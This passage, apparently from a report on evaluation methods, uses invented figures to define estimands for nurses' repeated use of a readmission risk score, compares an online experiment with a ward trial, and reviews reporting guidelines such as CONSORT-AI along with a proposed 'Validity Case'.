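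Defining the estimand takes particular care when people use a system repeatedly. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. The table illustrates them with invented figures for the sixth month of a trial.

| What the nurses have had | Deteriorations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Never the score | 200 |
| The score for the first time today | 196 |
| The score from the start | 188 |
| The score until yesterday, but not today | 204 |

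The immediate effect, which compares first-time use with no use, is 4 fewer deteriorations. The habituation effect, which compares long use with first-time use, is 8 fewer. Their sum, 12 fewer, is the global effect, which compares always having the score with never having it. The skilling effect compares nurses who have just lost the score with nurses who never had it. This effect is 4 more deteriorations, which suggests that the nurses' own judgment has weakened.

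A one-session experiment comes closest to measuring the immediate effect, but a hospital that plans to use the score for years needs to know the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly assigning decision-makers to have the advice throughout, never have it, or start or stop having it at different times.

The next table specifies two possible studies of the follow-up programme. Both involve forty discharge nurses, half of whom see the score.

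| | Online experiment | Trial on the wards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Difference in average points per patient, in one session | Difference in readmissions or deaths per 1,000 patients, over the first year of use |
| Cases | Patients discharged before the programme began | Every patient discharged in the year, randomly assigned to a nurse |
| What the model knows | Age, diagnosis, length of stay | The same |
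| What the nurse knows | The same facts, how often patients return, and the scoring rule | The hospital record and the bedside conversation |
| Decision | Mark the patients to enrol | Enrol patients, with 50 places a month reserved for each group of nurses |
| Proxy outcome | Readmission to this hospital within 30 days, without the programme | Readmission to any hospital in the region, or death, within 30 days |
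| Target outcome | Avoidable deterioration | Avoidable deterioration |
| Comparison | Nurses without the score, and the rational benchmark | Nurses without the score |

The experiment uses the earlier scoring rule, which gives 4 points for marking a patient who returned and −1 for marking one who did not. The choice of patients and the reserved places guard against the effects of past enrolment and competition for places.

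The last part of the specification lists the omissions.

| Study | What it leaves out | Claim that this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Bedside information | Nurses who override the score on the ward are making mistakes |
| Experiment | The effect of enrolment | Using the score would prevent readmissions |
| Experiment | Readmissions elsewhere, and whether each was avoidable | The score helps nurses recognise avoidable deterioration |
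| Experiment | Repeated use | The benefit would last for months |
| Trial | Whether each readmission or death was avoidable | Any reduction was entirely in avoidable deterioration |
| Trial | The nurse's judgment before seeing the score | Nurses followed good advice and rejected bad advice |
| Trial | Enrolment by the model alone | Nurses with the score do better than the score would alone |
| Trial | Other hospitals and later versions of the model | The same benefit would occur there |

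The trial covers more of the process, but it could easily be inconclusive. With 1,000 discharges a month, each group would have about 6,000 patients in the year. If 20% are readmitted or die, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, or 86 patients. Each group has only 600 places, so the difference would exceed the margin only if the score prevented about 14 more readmissions or deaths for every 100 places. Variation between nurses would widen the margin further. The specification should also state the smallest effect the study could detect. Otherwise, a manager may take an inconclusive trial as proof that the score does not work.

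### What reporting guidelines require

Several existing guidelines cover part of this specification. CONSORT-AI is a checklist for reporting randomised trials of AI in medicine. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, it adds 14 items to the general checklist for trials, on matters such as the algorithm's version, the source of its training data, the policy on updates and how people interact with the AI. Under SPIRIT-AI, the trial protocol should describe the system's intended use, inputs and interface. DECIDE-AI applies earlier, when clinicians first try a decision-support system on a small scale, and emphasises safety and human factors.

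These checklists help a reader identify the system and how clinicians used it. *Principles and Guidelines* criticises existing frameworks for assuming that the AI stays the same, neglecting spillover between participants and paying too little attention to whether a measure captures what it should. It also says that they largely lack guidance on reporting how people and AI interact, which seems to conflict with its own description of CONSORT-AI. It may mean that the existing items require too little detail, such as whether users changed the AI's output before accepting it.

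The 2026 document offers 33 guidelines for randomised trials of access to AI. It recommends that researchers name the population, task, organisation and AI implementation to which their findings should apply, and state what further evidence they would need to extend those findings. It also recommends keeping the model version fixed and using a stricter threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.005) for new causal claims. Among these guideline documents, it comes closest to the specification above, and it includes a table of what researchers can and cannot conclude from each kind of validity.

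But its principles focus on whether access to AI improves human performance. They cover the risk that a score rewards fluent writing instead of skill, but not outcomes that a decision changes or hides, or information that only the person has. Researchers studying the follow-up programme could state their population, task and setting in full and still count a nurse's correct override as a mistake. Listing the omitted causal links would reveal this problem.

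Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to agree on benchmark tasks, payment schemes and measures so that studies are easier to compare. Agreement would make averages easier to interpret, but if the benchmark tasks all left out bedside information, it would also worsen that omission across studies.

A specification limits what researchers may claim but does not cover what a hospital should do when the evidence no longer applies. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, address this with a document they call a Validity Case. In it, an institution states the claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim and the limits of that evidence. The institution also states what it will do if the justification fails, such as restricting the system's use, gathering more evidence or reconsidering past decisions. For instance,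 if the hospital adopted a new version of its model, it could stop using the score to refuse anyone a place until it had tested that version with its own nurses.
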